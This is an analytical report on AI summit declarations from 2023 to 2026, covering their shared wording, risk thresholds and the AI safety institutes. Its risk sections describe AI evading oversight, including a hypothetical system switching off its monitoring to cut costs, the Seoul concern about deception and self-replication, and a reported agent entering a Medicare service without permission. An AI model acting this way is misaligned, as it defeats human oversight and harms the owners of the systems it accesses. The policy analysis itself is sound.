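The most surprising omission from the Seoul and Paris statements is the Council of Europe's convention on AI. *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* (2024), a note published for the American Society of International Law, describes it as the first binding international agreement regulating AI. The Council of Europe adopted it on 17 May 2024, four days before the leaders met in Seoul, which may have been too late to reopen an agreed text. The Paris statement came almost nine months after the convention but refers to it only implicitly, through the word "works", even though it is the only treaty among these documents and the statement names UNESCO's voluntary Recommendation in full.

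UNESCO's text had the widest membership of the founding documents, but the Paris statement is the only later one that names it. The leaders in Seoul referred to "the UN and its bodies", which covers UNESCO and dozens of other organisations.

### The career of "safe, secure and trustworthy"

Governments also take over earlier work by reusing stock phrases, the best known of which is "safe, secure and trustworthy". Global Government Forum's *G7 leaders ‘take stock’ of AI amid calls for shared governance standards* reports that the G7 leaders still spoke only of "the common vision and goal of trustworthy AI" at their Hiroshima summit in May 2023.

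The longer phrase, "safe, secure, and trustworthy", came from the White House. In July 2023, its *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) set out voluntary commitments by several AI companies under the headings of safety, security and trust. Under safety, companies should first make sure products are safe before releasing them. The announcement that accompanied the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* names twenty governments the administration had already consulted, including all the other G7 members. It adds that the commitments should support Japan's leadership of the Hiroshima Process.

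The digital ministers of the G7 (2023) used the phrase less than seven weeks later, on 7 September, when they committed to "safe, secure, and trustworthy advanced AI systems". This appears to be its first use in a statement by several governments. The ministers also kept the older wording, reaffirming their commitment to "human-centric and trustworthy AI" based on the OECD Recommendation.

| Date | Text | Wording | Change |
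|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | G7 digital ministers | "safe, secure, and trustworthy advanced AI systems" | "Safe" and "secure" join "trustworthy" |
| October 2023 | G7 leaders | "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI systems" | "Advanced" dropped |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | "safe, in such a way as to be human-centric, trustworthy and responsible" | "Secure" dropped, "human-centric" and "responsible" added |
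| March 2024 | UN General Assembly resolution | "safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems" | Full phrase, now with a definition |
| May 2024 | Seoul Declaration | "safe, secure, and trustworthy design, development, deployment, and use of AI" | Applied to what people do with AI |
| February 2025 | Paris Statement | "human rights based, human-centric, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy" | Three terms added in front |
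| February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" | "Safe" dropped, "robust" added |

*The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* traces the resolution's phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" to President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023. The order may be the immediate source, since the United States led the negotiations, but the G7's ministers had used the phrase more than seven weeks before the order. When the Assembly adopted the resolution, the Permanent Mission of Japan to the UN (2024) claimed a different origin, noting that Japan had been promoting safe, secure and trustworthy AI through the Hiroshima Process.

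Dark Reading's *UN Adopts Resolution for 'Secure, Trustworthy' AI* counts 24 uses of the phrase in the resolution's eight pages. The resolution defines such systems as civilian ones that are "human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical, inclusive", respect human rights, international law and privacy, and are responsible and oriented towards sustainable development. Only "reliable" has much to do with accidents, and nothing in the definition concerns attacks on a system. A phrase that began as a heading for product testing had come to cover almost everything governments want from AI. This probably helped it win the support of countries with little interest in testing frontier models.

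The Paris statement expanded the wording further. Besides the version in the table, it lists as a priority ensuring that AI is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". This list of seven adjectives gives a government little guidance on what to do first.

The New Delhi declaration went in the other direction and contains neither "safe" nor "safety". Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* nevertheless has a section headed "AI safety abides", which cites the words "secure, trustworthy and robust" as evidence that safety still played a part. This reading has some support, because the OECD puts robustness, security and safety in a single principle. But "robust" does not mean "safe", because a system can keep working under difficult conditions while doing something harmful.

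The word dropped in New Delhi is still in use. In July 2026 Switzerland announced that it would host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. According to Rediff's *Switzerland To Lead Global AI Governance Discussions In 2027* (2026), its priorities include the "trustworthy, responsible, and safe use of AI", which is closer to Bletchley's wording than to New Delhi's. The *Economic Diplomacy* page of Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs still gives the full phrase as the country's aim in UN discussions.

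### Consolidation or repetition?

Supporters of this approach see it as consolidation, in which each text collects what governments have already accepted and brings in a few more governments. One reason it can succeed is that the texts leave room for different national rules. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that the Hiroshima documents leave each jurisdiction freedom, and that the guidelines of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, do not override any member's laws. Governments that regulate by statute and those that rely on voluntary commitments can therefore endorse the same wording.

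States can also skip one declaration and join a later one. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, calls what began at Bletchley "an iterative process of consensus-building". China endorsed the Bletchley text, stayed out of the Seoul Declaration and returned in Paris. Returning would have been harder if each new declaration had required states to accept all the previous ones.

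Earlier principles also gain supporters when later statements repeat them. The OECD Recommendation has 47 adherents according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, only five more than at adoption, but its principles spread much further through other texts. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) describes the G20's version as signalling "an emerging global consensus". *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) credits the OECD principles with helping the G7 and G20 discuss how different regulations could work together. More than 120 states co-sponsored the General Assembly's resolution, and *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* considers this broad support one of the main ways the resolution went beyond its predecessors.

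The G7 ministers' outline of September 2023 and the UN resolution share several passages. The ministers proposed that developers "publicly report models' capabilities, limitations and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". The UN General Assembly encouraged states, where appropriate, to raise public awareness of the "capabilities, limitations and domains of appropriate civil use" of AI systems. The nouns are nearly the same, but a company's duty to publish information about its own model has become a government's task of educating the public. A ministry could follow the UN version by running a poster campaign. The resolution's preamble does not mention the G7 or the OECD, so it does not direct readers to the stricter wording.

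UN News' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* reports that the American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, said the resolution was meant to amplify work already under way at the UN, including UNESCO's. That explains the Assembly's choice of sources, but the citation is still selective and favours the UN itself.

Later statements have preserved prohibitions least well. None of the four summit declarations repeats UNESCO's limits on social scoring and mass surveillance, or the General Assembly's call on states to "refrain from or cease" using systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law. In Seoul, leaders credited the resolution with having "solidified the global understanding on the need for safeguards", which fairly describes part of it but omits the call to stop using certain systems. In Paris, governments named both texts without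 repeating these limits. It is hard to argue that a verb like "acknowledge" carries over a text's prohibitions, though an endorser could claim that naming the text includes them.

The sharpest arguments against consolidation come from critics of the New Delhi declaration. Sharma (2026), in *The India AI Impact Summit, Beyond the Headlines*, argues that gaining many endorsers usually involves "incessant dilution of language", and that this made the declaration's seven pillars broad and generic. Digital Watch's *The New Delhi AI Summit between inclusion and fragmentation* adds that new charters, coalitions and platforms raised concerns about duplication and about promises from earlier summits that nobody had followed up. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* observes that follow-up was already a weakness in Paris, where participants promised more coordination without specific mechanisms or measurable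 benchmarks. Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, see both Paris and New Delhi as a clear move away from governance and safety towards innovation and national AI champions.

The New Delhi declaration repeats so little that "repetition" is an odd criticism of it. Konstantinos Komaitis comes closer to the real difficulty in DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026). He calls the declaration a "broadly supported baseline of principles" but finds it striking that it omits the UN's scientific panel and its global dialogue, which was due to open in Geneva that July. He takes the omission as a sign that parallel initiatives may develop in isolation. The omission did not cancel either one, since the General Assembly had created both by consensus six months earlier, but it let governments endorse the New Delhi text without saying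 whether they still supported the two bodies.

The defence of the shorter text is that it brought in governments that a fuller one had not. Sharma complains about dilution but welcomes the endorsement of the same declaration by the United States, China, the EU, India, Britain and Russia. The United States and Britain did not endorse the Paris statement, which had the longest list of citations in the series, but both endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which had none. Two summits are too few to prove that the citations made the difference, especially as the themes and hosts also changed. But the two Seoul texts differ in the same way. The smaller group's declaration names earlier documents, while the larger group's statement a day later names hardly any. If the pattern holds, the hosts in Geneva will have to choose between a declaration that cites the earlier promises it builds on and one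 that as many governments as possible will endorse.

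## What did governments agree about the risks of advanced AI?

According to TIME's coverage of the New Delhi summit, Britain started the AI summit series so that governments could coordinate against threats from advanced AI. The governments at Bletchley Park agreed that such threats exist, and the ministers in Seoul described two of them in some detail. The later summits did not build on either statement. In Paris, governments named only one risk, to the reliability of information, and in New Delhi they endorsed a declaration that does not contain the word "risk".

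### Bletchley: misuse and loss of control

The governments at Bletchley agreed that frontier AI poses the most serious dangers. Their definition of frontier AI mainly covers general-purpose models, but it also includes specialised systems that could cause harm and are as capable as the best models at the time. A program that only designs proteins could therefore count as frontier AI if it might help someone make a toxin.

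*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* distinguishes two ways AI could cause harm. The first is misuse, where a person deliberately uses a model to do damage, for instance to write malicious software. The second is loss of control, which it calls "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". For example, a company might tell an AI system to cut costs, and the system might switch off the software that monitors it because monitoring is expensive. Nobody intended harm, but the system is no longer doing what people want.

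The governments partly attributed both dangers to the fact that nobody fully understands what frontier models can do, which makes their capabilities hard to predict. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They did not estimate how likely such harm was or when it might occur. China, India, the United States and the EU all accepted the word "catastrophic", and no later summit produced a statement as strong.

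The governments agreed to work together to identify risks of shared concern and build a scientific understanding of them. They also agreed that each would develop policies to keep people safe from those risks, recognising that their approaches might differ with national circumstances and laws. They listed some elements of these policies, such as tools for safety testing, suitable measures for evaluations and more expertise in the public sector. They said developers of unusually powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but did not settle how dangerous a model would have to be before anyone had to act.

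Some participants wanted to go further. The UK Government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists ideas that they agreed to discuss again in Seoul and Paris. One was that governments would presume a model dangerous until its developer proved it safe, though perhaps only for models that had reached certain capabilities. Models would then have to pass "gates" before deployment. Several participants also expected voluntary commitments to need a legal basis eventually.

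### Seoul: weapons, evasion of oversight and thresholds

In paragraph 1.2 of the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers acknowledged that governments have a role, together with companies, researchers and civil society, in identifying risk thresholds. These are levels of capability or risk above which a model would pose severe danger without added safeguards. The ministers also recognised their role in promoting credible external evaluations of potentially dangerous models developed in their countries.

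To apply a threshold, evaluators could first test a model without its safeguards, for instance to see whether it gives an untrained person usable help in producing a toxin. If the result is above the threshold, the developer would add safeguards, such as training the model to refuse such requests and monitoring for suspicious users. The evaluators would then check whether those safeguards withstand determined attempts to get around them. The ministers did not specify what should happen if the safeguards fail.

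In paragraph 1.3, the ministers recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. "Meaningfully" presumably excludes a model that only repeats what is in a textbook, but the ministers did not indicate how much help would count as meaningful. "Non-state actors" excludes governments' own weapons programmes. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, both cited in the paragraph, already prohibit those programmes.

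Paragraph 1.4 covers three ways a model might evade human oversight: getting around safeguards, manipulating or deceiving people, and replicating or adapting without explicit human approval. The ministers referred to a model's "capability or propensity" to evade oversight, whereas the paragraph on weapons mentions only capability. Propensity matters here because a model might deceive people without being asked to, while a terrorist building a weapon already has the intention and only needs a model that is able to help. A propensity is harder to test for than a capability, since a model may behave differently in a test than in normal use.

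The ministers wanted more data on models with highly advanced "agentic" capabilities, meaning they can plan and carry out many steps by themselves. But they did not make action depend on that data, and in the same sentence acknowledged "the necessity of preventing the misuse or misalignment of such models", including by working with developers on safeguards such as meaningful human oversight.

In these paragraphs, the ministers did not list cyberattacks among the severe risks, although the governments at Bletchley had singled out cybersecurity. They also limited their frameworks for managing risk to "commercially or publicly available" models, which seems to exclude models that a company uses only internally.

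### What happened to the threshold proposals?

At the end of their statement, in paragraph W3, the ministers said they planned to identify thresholds and define dangerous capabilities. Their ambition was to have proposals ready for consideration before the Paris summit, less than nine months away. The UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* made this plan sound firmer than it was by announcing that countries had agreed for the first time to develop "shared risk thresholds".

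Governments do not appear to have published any joint proposal on thresholds, either by February 2025 or since. Research and discussion followed instead, most of it at the OECD. In the summer of 2024, the OECD's staff and several partner organisations opened a public consultation. *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems* gave the Seoul summit as its first example of the growing interest in the subject, and asked which kinds of threshold would be useful, how to measure systems against them, and what to require of a system that exceeds one.

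A survey of experts followed that autumn. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, invited 379 people, most from the OECD's own network, and 166 took part. Participants could mark how far they agreed with each of 98 statements. The survey distinguished four main kinds of threshold.

| Kind of threshold | What it depends on | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
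| Training compute | The computing power used to train the model | Easy to measure, but only a rough guide to danger |
| Capability | What the model can do, and whether its safeguards are adequate | Evaluations are still limited |
| Red line | A capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards | Experts have no common definition |
| Estimated risk | The probability and severity of harm | Reliable methods of estimating the risk are lacking |

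The experts generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, that outsiders should be able to verify them, and that governments should be able to enforce them. Most also thought that a company should disclose publicly when it breaches a threshold. They did not agree on what else the company should do, which is the most important question for safety. They were also divided on how to justify any particular threshold and how much weight to give computing power. The survey did not include a question on whether thresholds were a suitable tool, so its results may overstate support for them, as Schuett and colleagues acknowledge.

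An OECD expert group raised that more basic doubt in November 2024, when it discussed the first results. According to the OECD's summary (2025), some participants compared thresholds to speed limits, which make sense where danger rises sharply above a certain point but may not suit other cases. Others pointed to the large gap between what researchers can measure and what they would like to measure. The group also heard a proposal for a 2025 project on red lines in high-risk industries, but members were more interested in writing scenarios of how AI might develop.

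On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, the OECD and the UK AI Safety Institute held a discussion in Paris for experts and companies. *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (OECD, 2025), the programme for the event, cited the ministers' ambition from Seoul. But the first panel was called "Why (or why not) thresholds?", so experts were still debating whether thresholds were a good idea when proposals were due.

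The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports a discussion about whether frontier AI could have numerical risk limits like those in aviation. The American aviation authority accepts a probability of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing. Participants thought it would be difficult to set a similar figure for frontier AI because the systems keep changing, have many uses and have produced little data on past accidents. Others objected that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. The discussion left open questions about measurement, coordination and what to do when a model crosses a threshold.

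In *AI risk thresholds policy recommendations for the AI Action Summit*, the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, urged governments to adopt interim thresholds despite the missing data and revise them as the science improved. It argued that reasonable but imperfect thresholds would protect the public better than waiting. Governments did not include this proposal in the Paris statement.

The scientific difficulties explain only part of the failure. The ministers had asked for proposals to consider, which can be rough, and several companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, published their own thresholds in the same period. Sixteen companies had promised such policies in Seoul under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The developers mostly chose similar subjects, namely weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity and models that act autonomously. Governments could at least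 have published a draft based on that list. In August 2025, Schuett and colleagues still found it unclear which thresholds would be appropriate and how to set them.

### What Paris and New Delhi kept

The Paris statement, which the United States and Britain did not endorse, addresses safety in the three sentences of paragraph 5. In it, governments affirmed that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety", praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety, and noted the voluntary commitments launched there. They also promised to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity" and to continue working on transparency. The text that the Council of the European Union circulated on 7 February 2025, three days before the summit, does not mention weapons, loss of control or thresholds, and does not repeat the earlier summits' conclusions about severe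 risk.

The New Delhi declaration has a section on "Secure and Trusted AI", but it covers security rather than safety. In the text from India's Ministry of External Affairs, governments recognise "the importance of security in AI systems", along with voluntary measures by industry, technical solutions and suitable policy frameworks. Security usually means protecting a system against attackers, while safety means protecting people from what the system does. A secure model could still explain how to spread a pathogen. The words "risk", "safety" and "harm" do not appear in the declaration.

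The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in the declaration, including three times in this short section. One use refers to measures by industry. The other two describe the Trusted AI Commons (a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices) and its guidance note. The collection could help governments test AI systems, but the declaration does not call on any government to do so.

The declaration does not mention misinformation, surveillance or new pathogens, though some news coverage suggested it did. *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*, an AFP report carried by Khaleej Times, said the declaration struck "a cautious tone on AI safety risks" and listed these among the risks.

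The table compares what the four texts contain on severe risk. For Seoul it uses the ministers' statement.

| Subject | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | "Serious, even catastrophic" | "Severe" | Not described | Not described |
| Chemical or biological danger | Concern about biotechnology | Help with chemical or biological weapons | None | None |
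| Loss of control | "Issues of control" | Evasion of human oversight | None | None |
| Disinformation | A risk that frontier AI may amplify | None | Risks to "information integrity" | None |
| Next step on risk | Shared research and national policies | Proposals for thresholds before Paris | More work on information integrity and transparency | A better understanding of "security aspects" |

The omissions in the New Delhi text date from at least 10 February, when the Council of the European Union circulated a draft. The draft's section on secure AI is identical to the final one, and all ten uses of "voluntary" are already there. But the draft was marked "revised", so negotiators may have removed stronger language from an earlier version.

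### An agent in a government website

Four months after New Delhi, an AI agent did something close to what the ministers in Seoul had described in paragraph 1.4. White reports in *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach* that on 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching health statistics breached a reporting service of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public in September and announced an investigation. According to White, it was the first publicly disclosed case of an AI agent accessing a government website without human instruction, though companies' agents also reached other systems without authorisation in 2026.

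The case is a mild example of the problem of control that governments had recognised at Bletchley and Seoul, because an agent with an ordinary task went where it had no permission to go. It was not misuse, since the harm did not depend on a person with bad intentions. It was also far from catastrophic, as the agent was only looking for statistics.

The delay is at least as worrying. The Australian department learned of the breach by email on 10 September, twelve weeks after it happened. The four summit texts at most encourage developers to be transparent, and none sets a deadline for reporting such an incident to the government concerned.

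InfoCom's *Τα AI agents μπαίνουν στο επίκεντρο των κανόνων κυβερνοασφάλειας* (2026) describes joint guidance on AI agents that cybersecurity agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand published shortly before the incident. The agencies warned that an agent may pursue its goal in ways its designers did not foresee. They recommended giving agents as few access rights as possible, monitoring what they do and requiring human approval for actions with serious consequences. The guidance is more practical than anything in the summit declarations, but it comes from five close allies and is aimed at organisations that use agents.

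On 22 June, the same five countries warned that frontier models would transform cyberattacks and cyberdefence within months. Reuters reported, in CNA's *'Five Eyes' intelligence alliance warns*, that the three-page statement was light on detail and mostly repeated standard advice. Australian officials joined the warning four days after the agent had entered the Medicare service and more than eleven weeks before the department found out. Neither text responded to the incident, and governments appear not to have issued a joint response to it by early October.

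### Retreat or widening?

Critics say the later summits paid less attention to severe risks. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, told Fortune that people in New Delhi had discussed dangers such as loss of control "with greater urgency than ever", but complained that none of this reached the official outcome. Some policymakers told Fortune that the New Delhi summit had continued a shift from governance to commerce that began in Paris. Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* (2026) reported criticism that the declaration was too generic to protect the public.

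Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long campaigned for AI safety, said in Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure trustworthy robust AI* (2026) that the New Delhi commitments were "not completely inconsequential", because it mattered that there were any at all. He wanted countries to turn them into binding law so that AI development would not impose "unacceptable risks".

India's government presented the change as a way to include more of the world. Global Government Forum reported that its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, spoke of making AI accessible to everyone. He also called for "collective solutions for mitigating risks" and for human safety at the heart of AI, so he evidently saw access and safety as compatible. Switzerland's president, Guy Parmelin, took a similar view in October 2026, when he praised India for amplifying voices from the Global South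 that the debate had neglected (The Tribune, *President Guy Parmelin hails India's leadership at AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026). Brookings described the change neutrally, as a move from AI safety towards the spread and use of AI and its benefits for development.

The argument for widening the agenda has some merit. Even at Bletchley, participants disagreed about which risks should come first, according to the UK Government's summary as chair. Some feared that AI would increase inequality and discrimination, and that it would heavily affect developing countries, which would have little chance to build it themselves. For a country with no frontier developer, a shortage of computing power may well be a more pressing problem than where to set a threshold for models developed elsewhere.

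Governments had widened the agenda before without dropping severe risk. The Bletchley Declaration covers both catastrophic harm and the development gap. The Seoul ministers gave inclusivity its own section, and India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all endorsed the paragraphs on weapons and evasion of oversight. The concerns of developing countries are therefore unlikely to have required governments to leave those subjects out.

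The change in American policy is probably a better explanation. The United States had endorsed the Seoul statement under President Biden. Fortune reported that in New Delhi the White House official Michael Kratsios rejected centralised oversight of AI and urged other countries to build on American technology. Brookings concluded from the American endorsement of the New Delhi text that Washington may support cooperation as long as it is voluntary. If so, the ten uses of "voluntary" helped bring the United States back, but they do not explain why the text lacked even a non-binding sentence about biological weapons. India's priorities must also have played a part, since India chose the themes and wrote the draft.

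The same dispute has begun over the next summit, in Geneva in June 2027. Swissinfo's *La Suisse doit placer les risques au coeur du sommet sur l'IA* reports that members of every group in the lower house of the Swiss parliament want the discussions to centre on extreme risks and produce verifiable results instead of more non-binding declarations of intent. The Swiss government has chosen "innovation" and "trust" as its themes. Blick's *Albert Rösti pocht weiter auf minimale KI-Regulierungen* (2026) reports that Albert Rösti, the responsible minister, argued for as little regulation as possible. He hopes for a joint declaration that governments can develop further in 2028, when the United Arab Emirates will host the summit.

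## What was promised on AI safety institutes, and what was built?

The governments at the Seoul summit never produced joint thresholds, but they did act on another promise made there. Several had set up public institutes to test advanced AI, and in November 2024 nine countries and the EU linked theirs in an international network. The network is still active and completed its first common guidance in July 2026. By then the British and American institutes had dropped "safety" from their names, and the American one had stopped publishing its assessments of AI models.

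### What governments promised in Seoul

The leaders made the most general promise in paragraph 4 of the Seoul Declaration. In the copy from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, they "support existing and ongoing efforts" to create or expand AI safety institutes, research programmes or other institutions, "including supervisory bodies". They also "strive to promote cooperation on safety research" among these organisations. This wording did not oblige anyone to found an institute, and a government without one could cite a research programme it already funded.

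The leaders were more specific in their annex, which the UK government published as the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). They expressed a "shared intent to take steps" towards a common scientific understanding of AI safety, partly by making their technical methods compatible (paragraph 2.3). These steps "may include" sharing information about models and creating evaluations together (paragraph 2.4). The leaders also said they intended to coordinate their efforts and report progress (paragraph 2.5), and stated a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners" (paragraph 3).

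The ministers' statement came closest to a work plan. In paragraph 1.6, they "plan to share best practices and evaluation datasets, as appropriate", and to work together on guidelines for safety testing. They also recognised that testing methods should take account of different cultures and languages, a subject the Network soon took up.

As with the thresholds, a British press release overstated the promise. The UK government's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes* says the agreement "has committed nations" to work together on launching the network, and that their cooperation "will include" sharing information about models, where the leaders had written "may include". None of the three texts sets a budget, a deadline or a minimum size for an institute, or gives it any legal powers, so governments could keep the promise by doing little.

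### The institutes of the ten members

Britain launched the first institute at the Bletchley summit, with £100 million of initial funding. The UK government's press release lists the United States, Japan and Singapore among the countries that had followed by May 2024. TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* also counted France and South Korea, the summit's host, but South Korea did not yet have an institute. Asia Business Daily's *President Yoon* reported on the day of the leaders' session that the South Korean president was still promising to set one up. The Korean institute opened in late November 2024, a few days after the Network's first meeting.

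| Member | Body and earlier names | Start | Main tasks | Powers and money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | AI Safety Institute | Announced November 2025 | Monitoring and testing AI, advising the government | No power to regulate; A$29.9 million |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Research on the risks of advanced AI | No power to regulate; C$50 million over five years |
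| EU | AI Office, part of the European Commission | 2024 | Supervising general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act | The Commission can demand information, evaluate models and fine developers |
| France | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) | January 2025 | Coordinating the work of existing state bodies | No power to regulate |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | Evaluation methods and guidance | No power to regulate |
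| Kenya | A government office, without a separate institute at the Network's launch | Does not apply | Representing Kenya in the Network | Does not apply |
| Singapore | AI Safety Institute, based at a university | May 2024 | Research on testing and safe design | No power to regulate |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Research and evaluation | No power to regulate |
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute; "Safety" until February 2025 | November 2023 | Testing the most advanced models | No power to regulate; £100 million at the start |
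| United States | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI); AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Announced November 2023 | Voluntary testing and research with companies | No power to regulate; $10 million a year |

The EU's AI Office is the only regulator among them. The others depend on developers to give them access, and developers can refuse.

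Funding for the institutes bears little relation to where companies build frontier AI. The United States has the leading developers but spends far less than Britain on testing their models. The American centre received $10 million in fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Canada, which has far fewer frontier developers, budgeted about C$10 million a year. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the British institute has almost six times the funding of the American one and more than three times the staff. The two budget comparisons probably differ because they used different budget years or exchange rates.

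Some American politicians want to change this. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, told a House hearing in July 2026 that the centre could use more money, because the specialists it needs can earn much more in the private sector. In June the House science panel had unanimously approved a bill that would provide $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thought the centre needed closer to $100 million. He had proposed that sum as an amendment but withdrew it because nobody could yet tell how much the centre would require.

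The same bill would write the centre into law, which would make it harder for a president to abolish. The text from the House Science Committee (2026) uses the name "Center for AI Security and Innovation", which would be the American institute's fourth name if Congress passed the bill unchanged.

### Why Britain and the United States dropped "safety"

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, three days after the Paris summit. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons or to carry out cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. It had worked on weapons and cyberattacks from the beginning, so it kept its main subjects and dropped some peripheral ones.

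The British institute still tests the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities and misuse, and developers appear to value the results. Transformer found that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that the institute discovered, and none from the American centre. The institute also has good connections in government. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, its chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency.

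The American change was more political. In June 2025 the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced a "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" centre. Lutnick's reason, quoted by CIO Dive, was that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". That complaint does not fit the existing institute well, because it had no power to regulate. Under President Biden, companies had voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it, the Associated Press notes.

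Lutnick kept much of the technical work. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reported that the centre would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Its new tasks included looking for hostile foreign influence through the AI systems of "adversaries". Capacity Media's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'* adds that the centre was to assess international competition in AI and make voluntary agreements with developers.

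The centre, housed in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, made several such agreements. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. Developers often supplied versions with safeguards weakened or removed.

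These tests went further than the Seoul annex, which, like the ministers' statement, mentions only commercially and publicly available systems. A model's dangers are easiest to reduce before release, so the institutes' practice was better than what the annex described.

The centre's AI Safety Consortium, a group of about 280 companies, universities and other organisations, also dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium in May 2026. Its six new working groups include one on risks and impacts and one on chemical and biological security, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. FedScoop also noted that NIST had never published the consortium's goals or achievements, so outsiders cannot easily tell what the old version did for safety.

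By October 2026 the centre had become CAISSI, presumably because "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as industry's main contact in the government for testing and joint research on commercial "SI systems". NIST had described CAISI in nearly the same way in May, with "AI" in place of "SI".

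### The White House and the American centre

Changes in who controls the American centre matter more than changes to its name. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also been acting director since then.

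In May the White House had the centre take down its announcement about Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI while officials finished an executive order on AI. In June, officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government put the order into effect. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported that some in the administration saw this as Cairncross and his allies trying to gain more say over model evaluation. The centre kept testing models and sharing results within government.

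A plan emerged in October to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Kratsios. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites the news website The Information, adds that six months earlier Lutnick had invited the two men to help run the centre. In November the Associated Press, citing two former officials, reported that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

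Critics told the Associated Press that politicians might now soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, since a better-funded centre might also be more cautious. But as long as the centre does not publish its findings, outsiders cannot check whether officials are changing them.

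### The Network's work since 2024

The Network started in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its mission statement, which the Government of Canada published as *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), lists four planned areas of work: research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, common practices for testing, shared ways of interpreting the results, and help for countries in all regions to take part. The statement qualifies each area with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so every member could decide how much to share.

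Experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first joint test shortly before that meeting. It used Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download. The testers looked at the model's academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and whether it added claims that were not in the document it was working from. They mainly wanted to know whether different institutes would get the same result for the same model. They found that small differences in method could affect the scores, which matters if one government is to rely on another's tests.

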